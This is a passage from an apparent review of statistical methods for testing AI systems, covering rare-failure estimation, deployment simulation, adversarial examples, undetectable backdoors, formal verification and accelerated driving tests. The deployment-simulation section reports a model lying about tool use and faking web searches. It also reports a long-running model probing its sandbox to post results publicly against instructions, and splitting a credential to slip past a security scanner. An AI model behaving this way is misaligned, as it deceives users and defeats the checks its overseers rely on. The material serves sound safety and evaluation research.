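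At the other extreme, consider a thousand cities that differ only in how often it snows. Suppose half of all test drives take place in snow. For a city where a share s of drives is snowy, the average squared weight is then 2s² + 2(1 − s)², which is never more than 2. The radius is therefore at most 1, however many cities there are.

Partial overlap helps less than one might expect. Suppose half of the use in each of a thousand environments is common to all of them, and the other half is unique to that environment. For the best q, 1 + V is then about 266, compared with 1,000 for environments that share nothing. If 90 percent is common, it is about 16. Most of the testing goes to the unique parts because the tester still has to cover every one of them.

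Wu and colleagues achieve the upper bound by splitting the tests into blocks, averaging the weighted results within each block and taking the median of these averages. They use the median because one failure with a large weight can distort a single overall average. With 8(1 + V)/ε² tests per block, each block's average has at least a 7 in 8 chance of being within ε of the true rate. The median can be off by more than ε only if at least half of the block averages are, and the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks. A number of blocks proportional to ln(m/alpha) is therefore enough to cover all m environments.

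They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. Subject to a condition on the weights, any tester who draws independent tests from a fixed q needs on the order of (1 + V)/ε² tests. The proof compares two systems that fail with probabilities slightly above and slightly below one half, and differ most on the inputs with the largest weights. Their failure rates in one environment differ by 2ε, but tests drawn from q hardly distinguish them.

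The condition is that no weight exceeds a constant times the largest average squared weight, divided by ε. Without it, the divergence can exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose an environment gives a certain region a probability of one in 1,000, while q gives it one in a billion. This region adds about 1,000 to the average squared weight. Yet it can change the environment's failure rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so a tester who needs an accuracy of one percentage point can ignore it. Wu and colleagues extend the lower bound to adaptive testers under a similar condition, and leave open whether the bound holds without such a condition.

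The logarithm of m is unavoidable for some families of environments. Wu and colleagues show this with a set of inputs whose size is proportional to ln m. Each environment uses half of them, all equally often, and any two environments share about half of their inputs. Testing every input equally often gives weights of 0 or 2, so the radius is at most 1. Suppose the system fails slightly more than half the time on the inputs of one secret environment and slightly less than half the time on the rest. Accurate estimates for all m environments would then identify the secret one. Identifying one of m possibilities takes log₂ m bits of information, and each test provides only on the order of ε² bits, so the tester needs on the order of ln(m)/ε² tests. Going from a thousand environments to a million only doubles this number.

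The thousand cities do not require even these extra tests, because the failure rate in each city is a weighted mean of the rates in snow and in other weather. About 22,000 tests in each of the two conditions are enough to estimate both rates to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, and this gives the same accuracy for every city.

A finite number of tests can be enough even for infinitely many environments. If the probability of any event differs by at most ε/2 between two environments, their failure rates also differ by at most ε/2, so one estimate can serve for both. Wu and colleagues apply this to strings of k bits in which each bit is 1 with the same unknown probability. Each probability from 0 to 1 defines a different environment, but the number of tests needed grows only with the square root of k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

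All these results assume that the tester knows the distribution of inputs in every environment. They show how to divide tests among the environments the tester has foreseen, but give no guarantee for any other environment.

### Individuals and small groups

A patient may care much more about whether a system is reliable for people like them than about its average failure rate across a hospital. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) study this problem for predictions in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They use the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range that probably contains the drop in blood pressure a drug will cause. Existing methods can make such ranges correct for 95 percent of patients without any assumption about the distribution of the data. But the ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for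 older patients.

A 95 percent guarantee for each individual would be preferable, but no useful method can provide one without further assumptions. For failure rates, this follows from the two-system argument. If a patient's exact combination of age, history and symptoms does not occur in the test data, another system could produce the same test record but always fail for this patient. A rule that correctly bounds this patient's failure rate at least 95 percent of the time for every system must therefore give a bound of 100 percent at least 95 percent of the time, even for a system that never fails.

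Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved the corresponding result for predictions, which Barber and colleagues restate. If a method guarantees correct prediction ranges for every individual under every distribution, those ranges must be infinitely wide on average for almost everyone whose exact details have probability zero. Nearly all patients are in that group if the details include continuous measurements such as weight.

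Testing can still give a guarantee for large groups. If a group makes up a share g of use and the system fails for it at rate r, the group adds g × r to the overall failure rate p_P, so r can't exceed p_P/g. Barber and colleagues use this argument to show that if a method's ranges are right for 99.5 percent of all patients, they are right at least 95 percent of the time in any group that includes at least a tenth of patients. The guarantee holds for all such groups at once, including groups nobody defined in advance.

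Showing that the failure rate is low in every small group takes many tests. To show that it is below one percent in every group that makes up at least one percent of use, the tester has to show that the overall rate is below one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 tests drawn from actual use without a failure. If the groups are speakers of rare languages, each making up one in 100,000 users, it takes 30 million. Dividing users into 100 equal groups in advance and running 299 tests in each would also take almost 30,000 tests. Identifying the groups in advance reduces the number of tests only if the tester cares about a few of them.

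Barber and colleagues prove that no prediction method can do substantially better than this crude approach if the guarantee has to cover every possible group above a certain size. They also show that a modified version of a standard method works if the guarantee only has to cover a restricted collection of groups, such as groups of similar patients. The width of the ranges then depends on how varied the groups are, as measured by the VC dimension.

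Strict guarantees for each individual are impossible without assumptions. They become possible in the limit of unlimited data if similar people respond in similar ways, because one patient's results are then informative about another's. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists several methods that aim for relaxed versions of the individual guarantee, one of which assumes a particular form for the distribution of prediction errors.

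### Benchmarks and real conversations

Developers often test chatbots on public lists of harmful requests. Kaur checked how closely two such lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble real use by comparing them with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots, taken from the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 when measured from the words in each prompt and 0.19 when measured from embeddings. Their average similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

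The similarity figures alone are weak evidence. Requests for help with crimes naturally resemble each other, while real queries cover so many subjects that two chosen at random would probably have little in common. An average similarity also doesn't give the ratio P/Q, so nobody can use it to convert a benchmark result into a failure rate in deployment.

Kaur concludes only that these benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, which their designers did not intend them to do. Actual use also includes deliberate attacks, which the benchmarks might represent well. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

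### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model already in use can get much better test inputs from that model's conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and lets the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies serves as a forecast of the rate after release. This amounts to drawing tests from last month's P, with the linking assumption that next month's P will be similar.

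The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 behaviours it tracks, eleven concern harmful content or the user's wellbeing, such as hateful replies, and nine concern honesty and related matters, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample excludes business customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data, so the measured rates may not hold for any of these.

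For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and looked at the outcomes only afterwards. The forecasts were blinded, but they did not all precede the release. The team first registered them on 6 March, improved the simulation after the release, filed new forecasts on 20 April and began inspecting the outcomes the next day. Here are five of the 20 results, as rates per 100,000 replies:

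| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of the simulation's forecasts were accurate. For example, it correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its use of tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also predicted that *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, would almost disappear, and the behaviour instead became three times as common. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

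OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. With an error of that size, the forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be 15 or 6.7 times in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times the median.

The researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with two simpler methods, one of which extrapolates from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among harmful-content categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation did no better than the Challenging Prompts, with 8 correct predictions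 to their 9.

The other method assumes that each rate will stay the same. The simulation's forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so it did not beat this method overall. Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation forecast better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those cases, and nobody knows before the release which cases they will be. Still, the simulation did give some correct warnings, which a developer who always predicts no change would never get.

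Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, which separates two sources of error. The difference between the rates in this replay and those in actual use measures the error from the simulated environment. The difference between the replays on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 conversations measures the effect of the change in users' inputs. Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in what users typed from one version of ChatGPT to the next therefore mattered fairly little for these 20 behaviours.

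The forecasts were worse when the researchers used older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replays were right about which of two models was better 64 percent of the time. That is a modest loss for data two or three years old, and outside auditors, who have no access to OpenAI's records, can use WildChat.

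A system that recognises tests and behaves better during them widens the gap between testing and use, because its failures then occur only on inputs that the testers don't have. Testing with replayed conversations reduces this risk. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 5.1 percent of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of the records from real use and at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional evaluations.

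### Rare failures and new kinds of use

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit could happen almost 5,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of including it. They suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards with importance weighting.

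An unknown type of misbehaviour must occur more often than a known type to be found. The researchers assumed that their automated audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, and if there are at most ten new types, the audit can rule out only those that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. The only evidence that the audit notices new types is a single retrospective case, in which it would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before the model's release.

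The more basic limit is that old conversations contain only what people asked of old models. If a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, people will use it in ways those conversations don't include, and the ratio P/Q for those uses is infinite. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to such a jump in abilities.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, its instructions were to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model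 spent an hour looking for a weakness in the *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model because it detected an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so that the scanner would not recognise the credential. Each step might have looked acceptable by itself.

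Earlier models had stopped when they ran into such barriers, so records of their work would contain few situations in which a model had already spent an hour trying to get around one. In long tasks, the system's actions help determine what it faces next, so a more persistent system changes P even if its users ask for the same things. Sampling users' requests correctly doesn't remove this difference, because the simulation also has to follow the new model through the consequences of its actions. Williams and colleagues have begun to do this for programming tasks by having another model imitate the responses of outside tools. When the imitating model had access to the original records and code, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

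OpenAI paused access to the long-running model, built new evaluations from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can interrupt them. When the company replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

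Those weeks are better evidence than the replay, because the replay used situations OpenAI already knew about when it designed the safeguards. But they show how the model behaved with OpenAI's own employees, who were closely monitored. Opening the model to the public would change the distribution of inputs again.

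## When someone searches for the failing input

A low failure rate protects ordinary users, but an attacker is trying to make the system fail and may need only one success. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 rewordings of a forbidden request. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, someone who keeps rewording it at random has a 95 percent chance of succeeding within 3,000 attempts, and a short program can send that many requests. If the successful wording works reliably, the attacker can reuse or publish it, and the failure rate for anyone who copies it will be far above one in 1,000.

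An attacker who tries inputs at random needs 1/p attempts on average to find a failure, where p is the failure rate. Attackers who learn from each attempt, or who can inspect the model, may need far fewer. Safety against them depends on whether they can find a failure and how much effort the search takes, and a clean run of random tests doesn't establish either.

### Twenty million tests without an error

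*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) compared random testing with a search for failing inputs on an artificial task. A network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. By the rule of three, its failure rate was below about one in 6.7 million.

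The researchers then started from random points and searched for errors nearby. At each step, their program used the network's weights to calculate which small move would most increase the error, made that move and put the point back on its sphere. Within 1,000 steps, it found misclassified points on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

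A simpler network shows why random tests miss such errors. It calculates the sum α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and answers "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly if all the α's lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. In a version trained on a million points, 325 of the 500 α's were outside this range, but it also passed 20 million random tests. A random point's length is spread across all the coordinates, so the effects of the wrong α's average out. But if α₁ is above 1, the point on the inner sphere with z₁ = 1 and all other coordinates zero gives a sum above 1, so the network wrongly answers "outer sphere".

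Gilmer and colleagues estimated this network's failure rate at about 10^-20. Their normal approximation is rough for such rare events, but random testing would clearly be hopeless. Someone who can read the 500 numbers can find a failure immediately.

### How a tiny failure region can be close to most inputs

Suppose an input consists of n numbers, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of these numbers average about 1, so an input's typical length is √n, or 100 if n is 10,000. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is below t.

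Now suppose the system fails whenever the first number is above 4.75, which happens about once in a million inputs. An attacker can make any input fail by raising its first number above 4.75. Half of all inputs have a first number above zero, so for them a change of at most 4.75 is enough, which is less than 5 percent of the typical length of an input. The share of inputs within a distance r of the failure region is Φ(r − 4.75). This is 99 percent for r = 7.1, and all but one in a million for r = 9.5.

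A large change to one number might be easy to notice, but the attacker may not need to make one. If the system fails when the sum of all 10,000 numbers, divided by 100, is above 4.75, the failure region has the same probability and is just as close. The attacker can then cause a failure by adding less than 0.05 to every number. Random noise of the same total length would hardly ever cause one, because most of it cancels out in the sum.

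Both of these regions are *half-spaces*, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary. No other shape with the same probability keeps failures farther from typical inputs. This follows from the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, proved in the 1970s. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) states the inequality in terms of the median distance from an input to a region of probability μ. For μ below one half, this distance is at most −Φ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and a half-space reaches that maximum. A failure region with a probability of one in a million therefore comes within 4.75 of at least half of all inputs, whatever its shape.

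Making failures rarer increases this distance only slowly. To double it to 9.5, a developer would have to reduce the failure rate from 10^-6 to about 10^-21, and confirming that by random testing would take about 3 × 10^21 tests without a failure. The inequality does not apply to a system with no failures. It also guarantees only that a failure is nearby, not that anyone can find it quickly. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

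Several groups extended this argument in 2018. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, on a sphere, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any fixed error rate. Three networks with very different designs came close to the largest distance the theorem allows.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, 2018) considered images that a smooth generator produces from d random normal numbers. Let L be the most that an image can change when those numbers change by one unit. If no label covers more than half of the images, more than 80 percent of them are within a distance of 2L of an image with a different label. For comparison, a typical image has a length of about √d. This result holds for any classifier, even a perfect one, because the nearby image may really belong to another class. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision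 resists small changes, a smooth generator with many random inputs can't describe natural images.

Attacks can also provably transfer between models. If two classifiers disagree on at most one percent of images, and neither gives any single label to almost half of them, then for at least 96 percent of images some change of length 3L alters both decisions. An attacker who can't inspect a model may therefore be able to search for failures on a similar one.

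Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, studied images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Their bound depends on U, the highest density of a class's images compared with an even spread over all possible images. For a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images, the share that it mislabels, or that have a differently labelled image within a distance ε, is at least

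1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With an even spread, U is 1 and the share is 99.97 percent for ε = 1. Real images are not evenly spread. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If a class used only half of each number's range, U would be at least 2^3072, and the bound would guarantee nothing for ε below about 18, while common attacks on such pictures change them by less than 2. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions.

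The argument also works for inputs made of bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a result that an attacker who can change on the order of √n of an input's n bits can raise the error rate from one percent to one half. For example, if a system takes 10,000 random bits and fails when at least 5,116 of them are ones, it fails about one percent of the time. Half of all inputs have at least 5,000 ones, so an attacker can make any of these fail by changing at most 116 zeros to ones.

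### Whether real images behave this way

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the geometric explanation on real images. They looked for a region that contains a given share of the images and has as few others as possible nearby. If most images were close to even the best region they found, geometry would make nearly every classifier with an error rate equal to that share vulnerable.

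On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. One region contained 14 percent of the images, and 29 percent were either inside it or within the attacker's reach. A network that other researchers had trained to resist attacks misclassified 13 percent of ordinary images but 53 percent under attack. That is an increase of 40 percentage points, compared with 15 for the region, so geometry does not explain most of it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best region had 8.3 percent of images within reach, and attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against a network with a similar error rate, which is a much smaller gap.

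These figures may still overstate the limit that geometry imposes, because a better search could find regions with fewer images nearby. According to *It Is All About Data* (2023), later estimates put the achievable robustness higher, which widened the gap to existing networks. But finding such a region doesn't show that anyone can train a network whose errors all lie inside it. The experiments also concern error rates of one percent or more. Datasets of this size can't show how close typical images are to a region with a probability of one in a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain real adversarial examples by itself.

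The Gaussian argument is more reliable when someone adds Gaussian noise to a single image, because the distribution is then known. Ford and colleagues consider a network that misclassifies one percent of the noisy copies of an image made up of 3,072 numbers, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise typically moves the image a distance of 5.54. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original image. Ford and colleagues found that several image networks came close to this prediction, so errors under random noise can be a sign that much smaller deliberate changes will also cause errors.

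The absence of errors on noisy copies of an image is less reassuring. A network labelled 0.1 percent of noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the researchers predicted a miniature poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original picture, and their search found one at 0.189. When they accepted any wrong label, they found an error only 0.024 away.

### The training data that robustness needs

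*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to show that a training set can be large enough for high accuracy in ordinary tests but too small for robustness. Suppose there are two classes of images, each image with a million pixels. Each class has a pattern in which every pixel is +1 or −1, and one pattern is the negative of the other. Every image is its class's pattern plus noise with a standard deviation of 10 in each pixel. A single pixel is little help in identifying the class, but a million pixels together almost always identify it.

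A learner could classify a new image by multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by one stored labelled image and adding up the products. The sum is about one million if the two images are of the same class and about minus one million if they are not, with a standard deviation of about 100,000, so this learner almost never errs. But an attacker can shift every pixel of the new image by 0.25, a fortieth of the noise, in whichever direction pushes the sum toward the opposite sign. The stored image's pixels have an average absolute value of about 8, mostly because of noise, so the attack changes the sum by about two million and reverses the answer. If the learner stores the average of ten labelled images, most of the noise cancels and the average absolute value drops to about 2.6. The same attack then changes the sum by only about 660,000, which is too little to reverse the answer.

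Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method avoids this requirement in their model. If each image has d pixels and the attacker can shift each by ε, the number of examples needed for robustness grows at least in proportion to ε²√d / ln d. With fewer examples, the expected error rate under attack is close to one half, even though one example is enough for high ordinary accuracy. They found a similar gap in real data. A network trained on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks classified 47 percent of new images correctly under attack, about 50 percentage points below its accuracy under attack on the training images.

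Some kinds of data don't have this problem. If each pixel is either black or white, the learner can round pixels before classifying them, which removes any change too small to cross the midpoint. Schmidt and colleagues show that one example is then enough for robustness as well. Pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white, which may be why researchers have had more success with it.

The extra examples do not need labels either. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves that in the same model, a learner can use a few labelled images to guess the labels of many others, then train on all of them. The learner becomes robust with no more labels than ordinary accuracy requires, though it still needs a large number of images in total. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019)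 explains that robustness requires correct answers and answers that stay the same under small changes, and only correctness depends on labels. By adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues reached 62.5 percent accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 55.4 percent for a leading earlier method.

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some models additional data can make this drop larger before it starts to shrink. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, the methods of the time would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations to match human performance under attack. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips about 3,000 years.

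### Certifying every input within a distance

Random tests can support a claim about every input near a given one if the system uses a method such as *randomised smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the underlying classifier withstands this large random noise, no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the smoothed system's answer.

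The proof uses the same geometry as before. Suppose the classifier labels noisy copies of a picture "dog" with probability p, so the noisy copies with other labels have a total probability of 1 − p. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The probability of other labels rises most if they fill a half-space directly ahead, whose boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. It then stays below one half as long as the attacker moves less than that distance. "Dog" therefore remains the most common label for every picture within the radius

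R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

For p = 99 percent, the radius is 2.33σ. The argument requires no knowledge of the classifier's internals and covers infinitely many pictures.

However, the tester has to estimate p from a finite number N of noisy copies. The best possible result is that all N receive the same label. As with a clean run, p could then still be as low as alpha^(1/N), so the certified radius is at most

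σ × Φ⁻¹(alpha^(1/N)).

For alpha = 0.001, this gives the following limits:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1 million | 4.3σ |
| 24 million | 5.0σ |
| 5 × 10^14 | 7.6σ |

These are the copies needed to certify a single picture. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 copies and a σ of 0.25, so they could not have certified a radius above 0.8 for any picture, however robust the network was.

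A larger σ increases the radius, but the extra noise makes the picture harder to recognise. This is a serious obstacle in high dimensions if the attacker can change every pixel a little. Changing each of a picture's 3,072 numbers by 8/255 moves the picture by up to 1.74. With 100,000 copies, certifying that distance requires a σ of at least 0.46, almost half the range from black to white. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and the same change to each moves it by up to 12.2. The required σ is then 3.2, more than three times the whole range. A tester who knows only p can't prove a larger radius, because the wrong labels might fill a half-space in the direction of the attack.

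The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, so a developer relying on it must run the classifier many times for every answer. It also depends on a useful measure of distance between inputs, and nobody can add Gaussian noise directly to the words of a prompt.

### Failures that someone has planted

The geometric argument concerns failures close to ordinary inputs, but a malicious developer can also plant failures that only someone with a secret can trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant backdoors during training that no efficient black-box tester can detect. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the secret's length.

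Srivastava proves a related result for triggers that someone creates after the system is in use. Anyone who knows the secret can make the system fail every time, while an efficient tester without it has almost no chance of telling the system from a safe one. These failures can be common in use and still practically impossible to find, unlike failures scattered at random.

A tester with unlimited computing time could find the failures by trying every input, so these results depend on certain mathematical problems being hard. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, although much everyday encryption relies on similar assumptions. If they are, the buyer of a model can't rule out such backdoors by querying it, however cleverly, and needs some assurance about who trained it and how.

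### Proofs about whole regions

*Formal verification* uses a system's internal structure to prove that it behaves correctly on every input in a region. The network with 500 α's is unusually easy to verify, because it makes no errors on either sphere if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a fresh sample at every step instead of a fixed set of a million points, it met this condition. Checking 500 numbers therefore proved that the network was correct on infinitely many inputs, which no number of random tests could have done.

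Most networks are harder to verify. In a common design, each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If each neuron's sum is known to stay on one side of zero throughout a region of inputs, the whole network is a linear formula there, and its worst value is easy to find. But if 100 of the sums could be either positive or negative, there are up to 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations to consider. Verification tools have to rule out most of them without checking each one.

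A faster method calculates lower and upper limits for each neuron's output, layer by layer. It never certifies an unsafe network, but it may fail to certify a safe one. For example, suppose two neurons always output the same number, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The result is always zero, but the method only establishes that it lies between −1 and 1, because it ignores that the two outputs are equal. Such errors can accumulate over many layers, so a failed proof is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

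Size severely restricted early verification. Wu and colleagues cite 2017 verification methods by Katz and colleagues and by Ehlers. In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues wrote that researchers had applied provable guarantees to small datasets such as MNIST, but that designing robust classifiers for large, high-dimensional datasets remained an entirely open problem.

Even a successful proof usually covers only inputs close to one known input. Shafahi and colleagues point out that several early methods guaranteed robustness only around the training images, and this robustness often did not carry over to new ones. Random sampling can help. Suppose a tester randomly draws 3,000 images from actual use and, for each one, proves that the network labels it correctly and that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel alters the label. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95 percent confident that an attacker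 limited to such changes could succeed on at most one in 1,000 images in use. This bound is still an average over images, but it covers every permitted change to each image.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what counts as a failure. "No small change alters the label" is easy to write as a formula, but it is sometimes the wrong requirement. In a small study with human participants, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that about 10 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted their original label, so a network that kept the label would be wrong. For a chatbot, a proof would need a formula that separates every reply that helps someone commit a crime from every reply that does not, and nobody has one. Using another model's judgement instead would carry that model's mistakes into the proof.

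## Sampling methods that reach rarer failures

A run of tests with no failures can show that failures are rare, but measuring how rare takes many more tests. If the true failure rate p is small, the estimate from n random tests has a standard deviation of about √(p/n), which is a relative error of about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p tests. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million this precisely takes about 100 million tests, while three million tests without a failure would be enough to put the rate below one in a million.

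Random sampling soon becomes impractical as failures get rarer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses reference probabilities that other researchers measured with 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in that sample, giving a relative error of about 48 percent. For a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages, the limit of OpenAI's deployment simulation, reducing the error to 10 percent would take 20 million replayed conversations.

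Testers can use far fewer tests if they know something about where the failures lie or how the system behaves as it nears failure.

### Drawing risky inputs more often

Importance weighting can correct for an accidental difference between testing and use. In *importance sampling*, the tester creates such a difference on purpose, by choosing a Q that favours risky inputs and counting each failure P(x)/Q(x) times. The estimate is still right on average, provided Q can produce every failing input, and its variance is

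(1/n) × [Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − p²],

where the sum runs over the failing inputs only, because passes add nothing to the estimate. The best possible Q draws only failing inputs, in the proportions in which they occur in use, so that Q(x) = P(x)/p. Every test then fails, every weight equals p, and the variance is zero. But to construct this Q, the tester would already have to know F and p.

Knowing even roughly where failures occur also helps. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one percent of drives, and the driverless car under test crashes on one in 10,000 of those drives and on no others. Its failure rate is one in a million. If the tester simulates only drives with a cut-in, each failure gets a weight of 0.01 because cut-ins occur on one percent of drives. Estimating the failure rate with an error of 10 percent then takes a million tests instead of 100 million.

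Suppose the car also crashes whenever a lost tyre lies in its lane, which happens on one in 100,000 drives. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. A tester whose simulated drives contain no tyres still gets an estimate of about one in a million, and running more of these tests makes the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

Including tyres very rarely is hardly better. If one simulated drive in a billion has a tyre, a campaign of a million tests contains none 99.9 percent of the time, and the estimate is again eleven times too low. In the remaining campaigns, a single crash with a weight of 10,000 raises the estimate to one percent, about 900 times too high. These errors cancel on average over many campaigns, but someone who runs only one gets an estimate that is much too low or much too high.

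Testers usually address this by drawing some of the tests from ordinary inputs. If half of the tests are ordinary drives, Q(x) is at least half of P(x), so no weight can exceed 2. Among half a million ordinary drives, the tester can expect five with a tyre, and the chance of seeing none is below one percent. Measuring the cut-in crashes as well as before then takes about twice as many tests, but still 50 times fewer than plain sampling.

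For failures nobody suspected, the ordinary half of the tests works exactly like plain sampling. If all million tests pass, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about six in a million, because a failure could have a weight as high as 2. A million ordinary tests would have given a bound of three in a million. With importance sampling, testers need far fewer tests to measure the kinds of failure they already suspect, but it doesn't lower the bound on other failures.

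### Accelerated driving tests

The best-known use of this idea for driverless cars is a simulator in which the surrounding vehicles behave dangerously more often than in real traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained these vehicles on naturalistic driving data to challenge the car under test, and report doing so "without loss of unbiasedness". According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, the training leaves out the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected and keeps the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light.

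Feng and colleagues report that their environment makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. If that factor applied to the 275 million miles RAND calculated, 2,750 to 275,000 miles would be enough. They also tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add traffic.

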